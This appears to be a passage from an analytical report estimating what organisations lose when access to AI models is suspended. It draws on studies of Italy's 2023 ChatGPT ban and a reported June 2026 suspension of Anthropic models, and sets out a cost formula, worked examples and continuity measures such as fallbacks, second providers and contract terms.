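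The same researchers replaced this version with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users over the first four working days of the ban. Experienced developers produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine work such as fixing reported bugs. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two days. The researchers attribute this to ChatGPT often giving wrong answers about code, which beginners struggled to spot and correct.

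Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached a different conclusion by studying the whole ban. They compared 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When the service returned, developers reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more.

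The two studies covered different periods, which probably explains much of their disagreement. A developer can finish half-written code without help in the first few days, but is slowed later when starting something unfamiliar. The findings about beginners are harder to reconcile, because beginners gained from the ban in the four-day study but lost the most output in the four-week one. Perhaps they were quicker at first without ChatGPT's mistakes and then got stuck on problems it would have explained, but neither study tests this.

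The 6.4% average also includes developers who never used ChatGPT. If a third of the developers were using it and the ban affected nobody else, the average user would have lost about 19%.

Investors seem to have expected more serious harm. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, the asset manager Mirova's summary of research by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, reports that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban. A month of slightly lower output can't plausibly reduce a company's value that much, so shareholders were probably also pricing in a longer ban or further restrictions. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, a later study by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found a more direct loss, with Italian financial analysts issuing fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who covered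 the same companies.

This evidence is too old to indicate the size of current losses. In 2023 people mostly asked ChatGPT questions and copied the answers, whereas agents now write, test and submit whole code changes. Losing every comparable tool today would probably reduce a programmer's output by far more than 6.4%.

### What security teams and businesses lost in June 2026

The research firms Gartner and Forrester, which advise large companies, expected little damage from the suspension. In a 15 June note, *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (Mesaglio, D'Hoinne and colleagues, 2026), Gartner said the immediate impact was limited because the model had been online for only three days. Forrester thought most companies had not yet meaningfully built Fable 5 into their products. Both firms were judging the first few days, and neither measured losses.

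Legion LegalTech's lawsuit and the failed requests at Netlify show that some customers had already come to depend on the models. The effects could also outlast the suspension. In *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, the software company Cosmic advised its users that workflows that had moved automatically to Opus 4.8 would stay there until somebody switched them back. A customer who didn't know this could have kept using the weaker model for months.

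Security teams mainly lost time. The security adviser Camille Stewart Gloster said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the shutdown interrupted many of the companies with access to Mythos while they were still learning what it could do. She warned that a broad restriction could slow repairs and divide teams that include foreign staff. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* (2026) lists what defenders use the strongest models for, such as finding flaws, writing rules that detect attacks and analysing malware.

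Mozilla's results from before the suspension are the best indication of what was at stake. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, according to *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Its earlier work with Opus 4.6 had helped uncover 22 security-sensitive bugs. If the whole difference came from the model, a team that fell back to Opus would miss more than 90% of what it could have found. The true gap is probably smaller, because the two searches covered different versions of Firefox, Mozilla may have put more effort into the later one, and the fallback in June was a newer model, Opus 4.8. Still, the example shows why a result from ordinary programming may not apply to security.

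These accounts don't quantify what customers lost, and much of the harm they describe is predicted, including most of what Gloster warns about. The evidence indicates actual but scattered losses in June, and gives strong reason to suspect that security teams bore a disproportionate share of them.

### A formula for the cost

An organisation can make its own rough estimate with a simple formula:

L = S + D × V × g

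Here L is the total loss, S is the one-off cost of switching to a fallback, D is the number of days without the model, and V is the value of the work the organisation normally does with the model each day. The term g is the share of that value the organisation loses while using the fallback, from 0 if the fallback is just as good to 1 if the work stops.

Suppose a company does $10,000 of model-assisted work a day, spends $15,000 on switching, and goes without the model for 18 days.

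| Situation | g | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The fallback does nearly everything | 0.05 | $15,000 + $9,000 = $24,000 |
| The fallback does most of the work | 0.3 | $15,000 + $54,000 = $69,000 |
| The work stops | 1 | $15,000 + $180,000 = $195,000 |

The same suspension costs the company eight times as much in the last case as in the first. (A company that works only on weekdays should use 12 days for the June suspension, which gives $21,000 and $135,000.)

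Hua's programmers were probably close to the top row, since the upper end of the main interval, 4.3 points, is roughly 5% of a merge rate in the low 90s. However, the merge rate doesn't count any extra time they spent. Tests in other fields suggest that g varies a great deal. On a set of business-school cases, Fable 5 scored 88.0% and the much cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%, according to *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), so a consultancy doing that sort of work might lose almost nothing. On medical questions that included images, Fable 5 scored 80.2% and two earlier Claude models scored 62.3% and 55.0%, according to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). A user who fell back to one of the earlier models would get 22% or 31% fewer right answers.

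Test scores are only a starting point, because a wrong answer can do more harm than a missing one. An organisation can measure g better by turning the model off for a few days and recording what goes wrong. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a similar study, in which knowledge workers went four days without any language model and were then interviewed. The paper argues that people can see how deeply such tools have become part of their work only when the tools suddenly disappear.

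The formula also helps users decide whether to switch or wait, as they all had to on the night of 12 June. If work has stopped and switching would restore 95% of it, the company recovers its $15,000 in under two days, so it should switch at once even if it expects the model back within the week. If an automatic fallback already does 80% of the work, and the $15,000 would pay for a substitute that does 95%, the company gains only $1,500 a day and needs ten days to break even. A user in that position who believed the predictions of a quick return could sensibly have waited.

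Two kinds of loss don't fit the formula well. Some losses arrive all at once, for example when a company misses a bid deadline and loses the contract. In security work, an attacker may also exploit a flaw that nobody found in time. If a delay raises the chance of a $5 million break-in by one percentage point, it adds $50,000 to the expected loss, more than twice the loss in the table's top row.

### What continuity measures achieve and cost

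**An inventory of model calls** lists every place where an organisation's software uses a model. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to include indirect uses, since a sales platform or coding tool may call Fable 5 without its users knowing, and to check aliases and routing rules as well as model names. Forrester would also ask suppliers which models their products contain and whether they have tested their own fallbacks. Mesaglio and colleagues suggest ranking the results by how important each process is, how much it runs without supervision, how easily someone can undo its mistakes, and how much it depends on one model. The inventory mainly lowers S, because nobody has to search for broken tools during the emergency. It takes staff time, and it goes out of date whenever a supplier changes its software.

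**Tested fallbacks** usually lower g more than any other measure does. Mesaglio and colleagues warn customers against simply accepting the provider's substitute model. They would choose a replacement for each task and pause any task where lower quality or different safety behaviour is unacceptable. An organisation may also need to restore security settings that it changed when it adopted the newer model. Companies in regulated fields may have to check a substitute against their own rules and their promises to customers, which takes much longer during a suspension than before one.

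The formula gives an upper limit on what this preparation is worth. In the example, cutting g from 1 to 0.05 saves $171,000. If the company expects such a suspension once in ten years, it should spend no more than about $17,100 a year on its fallback. A company whose software already switches models smoothly would gain much less from this preparation.

**A second provider** protects against an order, technical failure or business decision that affects only one company. It requires another contract and security review, and engineers have to write software that can send the same request to either provider. They also have to adjust the instructions for each model, because two models can respond differently to the same words. A second provider can also bring new risks. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, launched that model the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as evidence that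 customers couldn't rely on American AI. But The Next Web points out that companies using Zhipu's own cloud would expose their data to the Chinese government under China's intelligence law. Downloading the weights avoids this problem, but the company then has to run the model itself.

**Records of users' nationality** could keep some staff working if a future order barred only foreign nationals. They would not have helped a company acting alone in June, because Anthropic could not apply the order by nationality. The records are also expensive and intrusive. Mesaglio and colleagues tell employers to budget for tracking citizenship throughout a person's employment, and they worry about a two-tier workforce in which some people have better tools than their colleagues. If 30 of a firm's 100 engineers are foreign nationals, perfect records would preserve access for the other 70, but those 30 would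 still need a fallback.

**Contract terms** move some of the cost to the provider. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) reports that most agreements with AI companies let the provider suspend a service to comply with regulation, so a customer may have no claim when a government intervenes. A large customer could ask for refunds of prepaid fees, immediate notice and help with moving to another model. Small customers usually have to accept the standard terms. Even a good contract can't require a provider to break the law, and Forrester warns that an order might forbid the provider from giving notice.

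When a withdrawn model has no adequate substitute, Mesaglio and colleagues say the work may have to "fail back" to people. They recommend training some employees to do essential tasks by hand, which is slow and costly but still works when no model is available.

### If a whole class of models is restricted

Most of this advice depends on a comparable model staying online. That was only partly the case in June, when customers who turned to OpenAI got GPT-5.5 because the government had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers. A future order could cover every company's models above a certain level of hacking ability.

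| Measure | One model withdrawn | Every model above a threshold restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of model calls | Finds what has broken | Still works, with more to repair |
| Tested fallback | Keeps most work going | Works only if the fallback is below the threshold |
| Second provider | Offers a comparable model | Fails for comparable models, though weaker ones may remain |
| Records of nationality | Help only if the provider can apply the rule person by person | The same, and every provider has to be able to do it |
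| Contract terms | May bring a refund | May bring a refund, but cannot restore access |
| Staff who can do the work by hand | Slow, for essential tasks only | Still works |

A company that pays for two leading American models would be better protected if it also had an older or weaker model as a fallback, because a restriction is less likely to cover it. That model will do worse in tests, but the leading models may be unavailable when the company needs a fallback.

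If the example company lost access to the whole class for 90 days and the best remaining model left it with a g of 0.3, it would lose $285,000. It would lose $60,000 if it could still use a close substitute with a g of 0.05. Security teams would probably do worse, because a threshold based on hacking ability would remove the skill they need.

Everyone would also move to the same remaining models at once. Hua notes that users arriving from Fable 5, which was only three days old, could have made Opus 4.8 slower or tightened its usage limits. If customers of several companies had to move at the same time, a fallback that passed every test when demand was low might be too slow or too heavily rationed to use.
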